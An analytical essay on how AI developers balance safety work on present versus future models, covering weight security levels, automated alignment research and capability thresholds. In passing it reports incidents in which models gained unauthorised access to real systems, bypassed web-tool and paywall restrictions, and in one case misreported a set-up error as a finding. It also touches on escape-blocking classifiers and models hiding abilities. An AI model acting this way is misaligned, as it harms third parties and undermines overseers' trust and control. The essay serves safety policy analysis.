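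The experiment used a much higher concentration of bad environments than ordinary training would, and another language model simulated the results of every action. Anthropic also stresses that cheating in training isn't the only cause of misalignment. The result is still relevant to later models because it links a mundane fault to behaviour that would be dangerous in a stronger system. The researchers could run the experiment only because their colleagues had spent months finding and recording real faults.

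The same document also shows the limits of foresight. In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden its defences because it had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its protections. The effort restricted access to model weights, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default and tightened the isolation of internal systems. But Anthropic overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computers, after a configuration error in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet.

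So well-informed people made a large effort and still missed where the next failures came from. One miss is weak evidence of how often this happens, and the hardening may have prevented other incidents. But the miss is still a reason not to set *q* close to 100%, even for dangers a few months away.

Staff will also apply their current routines to the next model unless someone changes them, and a missed warning could do much more harm then. Anthropic found, for example, that some of its reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, which left the environments in training longer. It had also relied largely on a single layer of defence in its cybersecurity tests. It monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

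Where two repairs prevent similar harm today, the one that leaves behind a tool, a test or a working routine should therefore come first. A patch to one model's behaviour may lose its value when the company replaces the model, whereas a better procedure for checking environments stays in use, so its *c* is much higher.

Experience with present models could still be a poor guide to future ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow. Such a change would lower *c*, but it would also lower *q*, since most preparation relies on experiments with today's models too.

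### Harm that counts in itself

The calculation so far has counted only extreme catastrophes. Smaller harms matter to the people who suffer them, whatever they imply about later models.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real systems. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the incidents it had reported in the summer.

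Even incidents with little impact create work for people outside the company. Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. A quick measure like this rarely takes much time from preparation for future models. Under Smith's rule, a repair worth only 0.2 that takes a tenth of a month scores 2, which puts it ahead of all four projects in the running example. But cutting off web access makes some evaluations less realistic.

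People can also deliberately use present models to do harm. Amodei described attempts at biological misuse, and Anthropic also worries that attackers could use its own or other companies' models to attack its systems. It considers this risk more serious as models become more capable. Attackers might use open models, which anyone can download, or closed models through illicitly resold access.

A developer can search for resold access to its own models and close the accounts involved, but it can't withdraw an open model that another company has released. Against attacks that use such a model, better defences at the target will achieve more than another month of work on the developer's own safeguards.

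### Would someone else do the repair?

Faults that annoy customers, lead to lawsuits or embarrass the company cost it money, so a profit-seeking developer will pay to fix them until another dollar spent on fixes earns no more than a dollar spent on better models. A safety researcher who fixes one of these faults may mainly free a product engineer to work on something else.

In the running example, Project A, the repair of the current model, scores 1 under Smith's rule. If there is an 80% chance that the product department would have done the repair just as soon, the safety team adds only a fifth of the project's value in expectation, and the score falls to 0.2. Project D, the misalignment study, scores about 1.7 and has no obvious commercial sponsor.

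Anthropic's actions in the spring fit this argument. During the hardening effort, it temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Moving these engineers did not take time away from preparing for later models. After the summer's incidents, developers have even stronger commercial reasons to do such hardening work.

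But companies don't have a commercial reason to fix everything. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. Amodei lists strong biological safeguards and the delay of the Mythos model among the steps that were good for safety but costly for the business. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps were expensive, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases.

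Both accounts imply that commercial pressure doesn't address every safety problem. It works best for frequent faults that paying customers notice, and worst for rare disasters and harm to people who aren't customers. Biological safeguards protect everyone, but they burden the company and the legitimate users whose requests the filters block. A safety team should therefore take responsibility for biological safeguards, even though they concern present models, and leave most ordinary product faults to the product department.

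A more radical version of the argument holds that some mitigation does harm, because visible failures make companies and governments take AI risk seriously. A team that quietly removes every small failure might therefore delay the response to a large one. Visible failures may have this effect, but that is a bad reason to leave a fault in place. Outsiders would bear the damage, and a developer can give much of the same warning by fixing the fault and publishing what happened, as Anthropic did in October.

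### How do developers divide their effort now?

No frontier developer appears to publish how it divides its safety staff or computing power between present and future models. The closest public figure is the 150 engineers at Anthropic, but it doesn't show the split. Anthropic doesn't say how many researchers joined them from model training, or how many people were preparing for future models at the time. Some reliability and privacy work also has little to do with catastrophic risk. The arrangement was temporary, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

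The figure does show that the safety budget isn't fixed. A company can handle a surge of problems with present models by borrowing people from its product teams, at least for a few months, without moving the people who prepare for future models. Anthropic did this only in part. The hardening effort took priority over other work, including research, where the security team thought it necessary, and in May the company moved staff from long-term security projects to general hardening.

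Even a developer that wanted to publish how it divides its safety work between present and future models would find much of that work hard to classify. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test environment and alerts a person. It protects against the models that exist now, but the company will need something like it for every later model. A more useful figure would be the share of safety staff whose work would lose most of its value if the developer replaced its current models tomorrow.

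### When should the balance shift back?

A developer should shift effort toward present models as the risk from them grows relative to the risk from future ones. Clymer expects mitigating present risks to deserve a substantial share of effort once AI speeds up software research about threefold, because models could then help dangerous AI spread, and weak safety measures would limit how much reliable work a developer could get from them. Cotra estimates that Anthropic is close to that point.

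Faster progress also shortens the time between present models and very dangerous ones. If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve at twice the earlier pace, the first very dangerous model may be closely related to one already in training. Repairs to the training process would then carry over almost completely, so work on present models would be nearly the same as work on future ones. Once *c* is as high as *q*, the inequality can't hold for any present risk above zero, and mitigation comes first.

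The nature of the incidents matters as much as their number. For its September analysis of the summer's events, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. In the actual incidents, however, the models kept to the exercise they were given, never hid evidence or tried to coordinate with other agents, and sometimes tried to stop.

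Other developers may already face a higher risk. Benton points to hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and thinks Anthropic has avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck. If a developer's models began to hide their actions or pursue aims outside their task, the developer would have good reason to move people from preparation to mitigation immediately, even if its estimate of the later risk had not changed.

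## What must start now, and what can wait until AI systems can help?

A company that prepares mainly for the early arrival of advanced AI still has to choose which preparations to begin this month. The lead-time rule is to start whatever takes longest, and the postponement rule is to postpone whatever AI systems will soon do much faster.

The two rules can give opposite answers. Suppose AI makes every kind of work ten times as fast from month 12. A team that starts protecting model weights (C) today finishes in month 24, but a team that waits for the AI finishes in month 12 + 24/10 = 14.4. Waiting is a mistake for the methods for checking AI safety research (B), because the team could finish them in month 6 without help and only in month 12.6 with it. In general, if help arrives after *T* months and makes a job of *t* months *s* times as fast, waiting finishes the job earlier only when *T*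 < *t*(1 − 1/*s*). Long jobs meet this condition most easily, so the longest project would be the best one to postpone.

That result depends on AI speeding up every part of the job, which is far from true of the security of model weights.

### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for this work, with five security levels (SLs) defined by the attackers each should stop. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They focused on weights because theft is irreversible and because a thief who has the weights needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal.

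| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, reviews by outside testers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
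| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted requirements for the highest security level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They plan for an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with skills years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. The requirements are mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research.

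In their design, the company develops and trains its models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it are smaller "weight enclaves", each at a single site, where only tested and cryptographically signed software may run. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. At 1 megabyte per second, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take about 23 days, compared with under six hours at 100 megabytes per second. The lower limit gives guards time to notice a theft even if every other defence fails. But it also hinders legitimate work, because larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

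### How long SL5 takes and how far developers have got

RAND said only that some of the work "may require years". The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from the American think tank IFP, calls for a national effort that IFP expects to need two to three years of government coordination. These targets come from people who favour the work, and no AI company has yet reached SL5, so the true lead time could be longer.

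According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5, and on the default path SL5 will probably come after AI research is automated. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 supports this, since it falls a year or two before the Task Force's target. Anthropic doesn't plan to complete most of its general security improvements until July 2027.

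In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team blamed this partly on an "incentive problem". An isolated network slows a company's researchers every day, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

### Chips, buildings and governments

Some of the slowest work is adding security features to AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues want the chips to protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them or handles the hardware. Engineers must design such features into a chip before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so a developer has to persuade the manufacturer years before buying the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still rely on the computer's main processor to keep other software out of their memory, and manufacturers generally don't design chips to resist physical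 attacks. A developer could avoid some of this dependence by running only small programs that it has proved cannot leak data, but its software would be more complicated.

Buildings also take years. The draft standard calls for rooms with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, no wireless devices and generally no windows. Builders should install as much of the shielding as possible during construction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build, and Meta's Hyperion site will take four or five. A company that starts building this month without planning for SL5 could have to rebuild its new data centre soon after it opens.

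Another part of the work depends on how fast governments act. A private company can check public records and interview references, but it can't investigate staff as an intelligence agency can. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts or new laws. Clymer's contacts told him that agencies should also test companies' defences as they are built, because the agencies have years of experience breaking into companies and know unpublished methods. IFP's list of government bodies for the sprint includes the Defense, Commerce and Energy Departments and the National Security Agency. Cooperation on that scale is hard to arrange in the last few months.

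The same is true of technology for verifying international agreements on AI. IFP recommends a consortium of government and industry, shared hardware for testing, and a fully verifiable data centre, none of which one developer could supply alone.

AI systems can help with much of the software, and perhaps with chip design. They will do less to shorten construction, manufacturing or negotiations with officials. Suppose C takes 2 months of writing specifications and signing contracts, 16 months of waiting for suppliers, and 6 months of installation and testing. If AI triples the team's speed from month 12 but doesn't affect the suppliers, a team that starts now finishes in month 20, while one that waits for the AI finishes in about month 31.

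A project with a long lead time also need not occupy the team the whole time. In this version of C, the team can sign the contracts first and do the other projects while it waits. It finishes the misalignment study (D) in month 5, B in month 11, the repair (A) in month 13 and C in month 24. With an average deadline of 24 months, this order has an expected value of 22.7, compared with 19.3 for the best order when C occupied the team for two full years. The earlier warning against starting with C applies only to the months the team spends working on it.

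RAND generally recommends completing one security level before paying for the next, since costs rise steeply. But if a company needs several levels within a few years, RAND recommends starting the slow measures from the higher levels in parallel.

The whole programme may not be worth its cost. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. At one extreme was the view that SL3 is enough against any attacker, and at the other that no system can hinder the strongest states much. If either view is right, much of the spending on SL5 is wasted. Even perfect protection of weights would not keep a company's methods secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that researchers carry this knowledge in their heads and can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

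Given these doubts, a developer can keep SL5 possible without committing to the whole system yet. It can specify chips and leave room for shielding now, which costs much less than operating in isolation, and build the rest if the evidence later favours it.

### What eight months of AI help could be worth

The case for waiting is strongest in research. Clymer expects that if timelines are short, most progress on safety will come late, when researchers have powerful AI to help them. In his example, AI makes safety research ten times as fast for 8 months, which equals 80 months of ordinary research, or almost seven years.

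Both numbers are illustrative, and changing either one changes the result considerably. In Cotra's simple model, ten times as much labour speeds up progress only about threefold (√10 ≈ 3.2), which would turn the same 8 months into about 24 months of ordinary research. If the help lasted only 2 months, a tenfold speed-up would yield 20 months of ordinary research, and a threefold speed-up would yield 6.

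These figures show how much effort a developer should put into learning to judge AI-made research. Suppose the developer has 24 months of ordinary research before AI systems can help, and can then use only some of what they produce because it can't tell whether the rest is right. Project B raises the usable share but takes six months that the team could have spent on ordinary research. The last column gives how much the usable share must rise to make up for those six months.

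| Speed-up | Months of help | Equivalent in ordinary research | Share of all research done with AI help | Rise in usable share that repays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80 months | 77% | 7.5 percentage points |
| 3 | 8 | 24 months | 50% | 25 points |
| 10 | 2 | 20 months | 45% | 30 points |
| 3 | 2 | 6 months | 20% | 100 points |

With Clymer's numbers, B is worth doing if it raises the usable share from, say, 30% to 37.5%. With those in the bottom row, it would have to make completely useless output completely reliable, and the team would do better to continue its own research. The case for B therefore depends on AI systems helping for a substantial period, though that period can be much shorter, or the help much weaker, than Clymer assumes.

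Slow checking also limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose people spend 20% of a project's time checking results, and AI does the other 80% of the work ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of its former time, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. Eight months of AI help would yield 29 months of research, compared with 80 if the whole project ran ten times as fast. If better methods halved the checking time, the yield would rise to 44 months. If the AI instead worked a hundred times as fast and the checking time stayed the same, the yield would be only 38 months.

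Most of the preparations Clymer lists address this bottleneck. He wants reliable records of what AI agents do on the company's servers, tools that give human overseers more useful information, and better ways to test whether a safety method works. He also wants training techniques that can improve an agent when each judgement of its work takes a lot of time or money. He thinks that if powerful AI help arrived suddenly, companies would waste a lot of it because so few people have thought hard about how to evaluate safety.

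### How far can a developer hand over research?

Mathematics is a field where people can check some AI research with almost no effort. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. This means that the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 arithmetic operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. OpenAI formalised the result in Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so mathematicians don't have to trust the model that found the proof. They only have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does.

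Very little safety research comes in a form that a proof checker such as Lean can verify. For example, there is no agreed formal statement of "this model will not deceive its users" to check.

Everyday research work is a better guide, and Epoch AI has tested models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Staff graded the work by hand, and found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard on average and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have AI systems review AI-made research.

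*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of such a mistake from the previous round. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models instead of a fault in its own set-up. In a safety test, the same error could lead a company to believe that a model can't do something dangerous when it had only reached its text limit.

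What AI can do is changing quickly, though. In February, one of Epoch's researchers tried to automate his own tasks, and AI failed all of them. In October, the two leading models scored 65%, and Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. By mid-November, the best average score was 17 points higher. But as Hong and colleagues stress, models may be earning the points that are easiest to get, and an employee who handed in any of this work would have had to revise it.

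AI has done far better on safety problems that existing tests can score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce, one at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agent then used scores from public safety tests to improve its method, while trying to preserve the model's general ability.

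The agents' best methods greatly reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same tests, and theirs did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start with didn't help.

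Eight hours is a short time for a research project, and the comparison is with the agents' best methods. Even so, a developer would struggle to justify assigning a scarce alignment researcher to a fault of this kind before trying an agent. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the agents could draw on three separate public tests for privacy violations alone. People had already decided what counts as a violation and how to detect one.

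Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to find ways for weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. That problem is closer to the one people will face with superhuman AI, but researchers can still measure the result by how well the stronger model performs. Without such a measure, the agents' speed may do harm. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because the people judging their work miss the errors.

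In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the alignment work that a developer might hand over to AI into three types. Empirical research means running experiments towards a goal already chosen, and he thinks it suits present AI best. Conceptual research means working out what the goal should be and how to measure it. Direct work means making a particular system better aligned, for instance by improving its training data. He expects hidden misalignment in the AIs doing the work to do more damage in some types than in others.

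The experiment by Chen and colleagues combined empirical research with direct work, and people did the conceptual part, which was choosing the faults and tests. So a developer's staff should now do mostly conceptual research, because the agents can't start on the rest until somebody has defined success.

### Can a developer count on the help?

The period when AI can help with safety research may be much shorter than eight months, because the same AI can also speed up capabilities research. Suppose it would take 24 months at the ordinary pace to get from the first AI able to do safety research to the first very dangerous one. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the gap shrinks to 2.4 months. In that time the company does 24 months' worth of safety research, the same amount it would have done without AI help.

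A company gains from AI help only if that help speeds up safety research more than capabilities. Clymer's 80 months would require safety research to go ten times as fast while capabilities advance only three times as fast. A company could achieve this by giving safety more of its AI labour and computing power, or by delaying its next model. A company that plans to rely on AI help is therefore also promising to make such choices under pressure.

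Even a long period helps little if nobody can trust the results. An undetected error may be worse than no result, because the company will rely on it when training or releasing a model. If one such error does nine times as much harm as a correct result does good, using the research does more harm than good once more than 10% of the results contain one. A misaligned system could also plant errors on purpose.

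Some protection against this comes from work that the company needs to do anyway. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model that sabotages research or copies itself out as a kind of insider. Their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at such models, but they note that defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against these models. An isolated network with strict limits on outgoing data, for example, would hold back such a model as well as a thief. C is therefore useful for both rules, which is another reason to start it without waiting for AI help.

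A developer's board should worry most about the objection that postponement can excuse neglect. "AI will do it later" is easy to say and may be impossible to disprove until it is too late. As Wiblin pointed out, no share of AI labour has been committed to the work, which makes the excuse even easier to use.

A developer that stops doing alignment research until AI is ready to do it might also be left with nobody who can supervise the AI. Someone who has spent two years running alignment experiments has learned how they go wrong, and the developer will need that judgement when AI produces thousands of experiments.

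One remedy is for a team to rehearse the plan by giving a current model a small piece of the postponed research, planting a few errors in the results and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers miss most of them, the company isn't ready to rely on the plan. The company should also name someone responsible for each postponed task who can report that the plan is no longer working.

### A test for sorting tasks

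A developer can sort most of its safety work with three questions, asked in this order.

1. **Does the task depend on people outside the company?** If a supplier, builder or government has to act, the company should make the request now, even if its own share of the work can wait.
2. **How does the lead time compare with the time available?** Leaders can pick an early but plausible deadline and subtract the time that the task would take *with* AI help. If little or nothing is left, the task should start now.
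3. **Can people check the result much faster than they could produce it?** If so, the task is a good candidate for postponement. If not, the company should first work on a way to check it.

| Task | Depends on outsiders? | Lead time | Easy to check? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Yes, manufacturers | Years | Partly | Start now |
| Shielded data centre | Yes, builders | 1–3 years or more | Mostly | Plan before construction |
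| Vetting staff for SL5 | Probably, governments | Unknown | No | Start talks now |
| Methods for checking AI research (B) | Little | 6 months | No | Finish before the help arrives |
| Deciding what to measure in alignment | No | Unknown | No | People start now |
| Reducing a fault that has good tests | No | Days or weeks | Yes | Give it to AI |
| Designs for defences against superhuman AI | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Mostly wait |

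The entries are judgements and will soon be out of date, especially in the column on checking. Defences against superhuman AI can mostly wait, for the reason Clymer gave for ranking them low.

Repairing the current model (A) may no longer compete with the other projects. If public tests measure the fault well, agents like those Chen and colleagues used could attempt the repair this week, and the team would only have to check the result. If the fault has no good test, writing one is the part worth a researcher's time, because the company can reuse it on the next model.

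The misalignment study (D) only partly passes the third question, and AI could probably run many of its experiments within a year. It should still go ahead now because its main purpose is to persuade governments and other companies to act, and they need a long time to prepare.

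## Should priorities change on a date or on a measured capability?

Counting back from a plausible deadline still requires somebody to choose the deadline. A developer can avoid that by setting a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability that triggers a required action. For example, it might decide to finish its methods for checking AI safety research (B) as soon as a model can run a week-long research project without help. The trigger comes early if dangerous AI comes in 2027, and if it doesn't come until 2040, the company hasn't worked for years on a protection that nobody needed yet.

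Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes rules that take effect when a model reaches a capability threshold. In his main example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. People who disagree about a risk can still agree on a rule like this, because someone who doubts that models will ever reach the threshold gives up little by promising to act if they do.

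Climate and water planners have used the same idea for longer, calling it adaptive planning. They choose signposts, which are things to measure, and decide in advance what they will do when a measurement reaches a certain value. The Californian water agency that RAND studied used a simple version, checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand. London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, tracks sea level and other indicators, and planners can bring decisions forward if the water rises faster than expected. Large flood defences take many years to design and build, so the planners have to decide long before the existing ones become too low.

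### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still listed by Anthropic as the current version on 2 December. It covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or global stability. Anthropic has no fixed test for choosing which risks to assess, but it promises to explain its choices in its regular Risk Reports. Of the policy's four thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned systems with enough access to commit serious sabotage, and one concerns automated research.

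A company can meet the research threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", the doubling of progress described earlier. The doubling is measured against the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and the trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

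In Anthropic's example of doubling, training compute triples in a normal year and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful, so "effective compute" grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling that pace would fit two years of growth into one, so effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to have:

- completed ambitious research projects on security
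- central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats
- systematic alignment assessments, which include looking inside the models
- an internal method of finding jailbreaks that beats its outside testers
- Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one independent reviewer

The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a leading state nor the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Protecting against states probably requires security around RAND's SL4. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promises to delay its models as needed if it clearly leads the field, or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it has yet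 to match.

Anthropic has weakened its commitment. Until February 2026, it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise because if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. In April it clarified that the research threshold refers to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This is because the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

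### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI has five explicit criteria for admitting a risk, and a capability must meet all of them. The Decoder reported that the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualify. OpenAI puts less well understood dangers in separate research categories. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), these include models that hide their abilities or resist being shut down. Requiring measurability is awkward here, because a model that is better at hiding its abilities is both more dangerous and harder to measure.

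OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of its three main risks. The company doesn't release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. For self-improvement, a model is High if its effect is roughly that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it is a better research scientist than any human, or if it leads to a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

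OpenAI introduced this version in April 2025 and removed the low and medium levels. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document for new laws in California and the European Union, but kept the older framework as its foundation.

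The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" by what a model would need to be able to do to cause severe harm. Two of them concern AI research. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. The first calls for security around SL3 and the second for around SL4. This version also added a level for harmful manipulation and required safety reviews before large internal uses of a model that reaches a research level, as well as before releases. The company also sets "alert thresholds" in its tests, meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing.

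### How far apart are the research thresholds?

These thresholds use different measures, but a simple model puts most of them on one scale. In this model, compute and software contribute equally to progress, as in Anthropic's example, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. If software progress becomes *s* times as fast, overall progress becomes (1 + *s*)/2 times as fast. In Cotra's model, the speed-up in research labour is *s*².

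| Threshold | Progress as a whole | Software (AI research acceleration) | Research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of preparation in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3 |
| End of Clymer's rules | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| OpenAI's Critical level, by pace | 5 | 9 | 81 |

Clymer's threefold figure and Anthropic's twofold one therefore correspond to about the same moment, although Clymer guessed that his would raise the overall pace only 1.5-fold. The 81 shouldn't be taken literally, but it does show that OpenAI's threshold comes much later. Google DeepMind's first research level has no number, so it can't go in the table.

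*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* mainly objects that the red line would take effect too late. At five times the normal pace, 35 months of ordinary progress could happen in the seven months before the company had to act. The essay also objects that OpenAI never defined a "generational improvement", and that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in its report on GPT-5.5 that no outsider had evaluated. It proposes a halt when models have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person two months, with an independent body using METR's tests to judge this. That would be clearer, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who work at METR, warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's tests may therefore be becoming less suitable for deciding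 when to halt.

### Is the warning long enough?

A threshold helps only if the warning it gives is at least as long as the lead time of the response. Suppose ability doubles every *T* months and the threshold lies *n* doublings below the dangerous level. Let *d* be the delay before the company notices that it has crossed the threshold, and *L* the lead time. The response is ready in time if

*n* × *T* − *d* ≥ *L*.

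The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI systems' cyber ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026.

A company might plan to start protecting its model weights (C) when models can do four-hour cyber tasks, because it thinks 64-hour tasks would be dangerous. Task length has to double four times to go from four hours to 64. If the company takes two months to notice that models have reached four hours, then under the November estimate of eight months per doubling, it has 4 × 8 − 2 = 30 months left. C takes 24 months, so it would be finished six months early. Under the February estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, the company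 has 4 × 4.7 − 2 = 16.8 months, and C would be more than seven months late. To finish on time, the company would have needed to set its threshold at tasks of about 1.4 hours.

The same threshold still works for B, which takes only six months.

So a company that uses a capability threshold still needs forecasts. It has to estimate how fast capability will grow from the threshold to a dangerous level, instead of when dangerous AI will arrive. This is easier because recent data bear directly on it, but the institute's estimate still changed by a factor of 1.7 in three months, and newer models then exceeded the revised trend.

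Anthropic's early policy set an explicit safety margin. The company aimed to keep a sixfold gap in effective compute between the level its tests would flag and the dangerous level. At the ninefold annual growth in its later example, that gap would last about ten months, or about five at twice the pace. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed gap with informal estimates because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the gap should be. In March 2025, it also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive neatly grouped in levels. Bowman's checklist had treated that promise as important. Both of Anthropic's explanations are reasonable, but the policy lost two measures meant to give more warning.

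### What the 26% measures

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate for August alongside other measures of the pace of development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

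The estimate builds on a list from Epoch AI that divides a frontier company's research into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Epoch's staff rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Epoch called the list a first attempt and asked readers to report missing tasks. Anthropic used ratings by its own models for the 26% figure. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

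Even a perfectly accurate measure of the share of tasks Claude leads would not show how much faster research goes. Suppose a group of researchers used to finish 100 tasks a month, and now they still finish 100 while Claude leads another 35. Claude's share is 35/135, or 26%, and output has risen 1.35-fold. But suppose AI tools also help the researchers with the tasks they lead themselves, so that they finish 300 while Claude leads 105. Claude's share is again 26%, but output has quadrupled. In Cotra's model, software progress becomes about 1.2 times as fast in the first case and about twice as fast in the second. If Claude instead took over 26 of the original 100 tasks and the researchers did nothing extra, its share would also be 26%, but research would not speed up.

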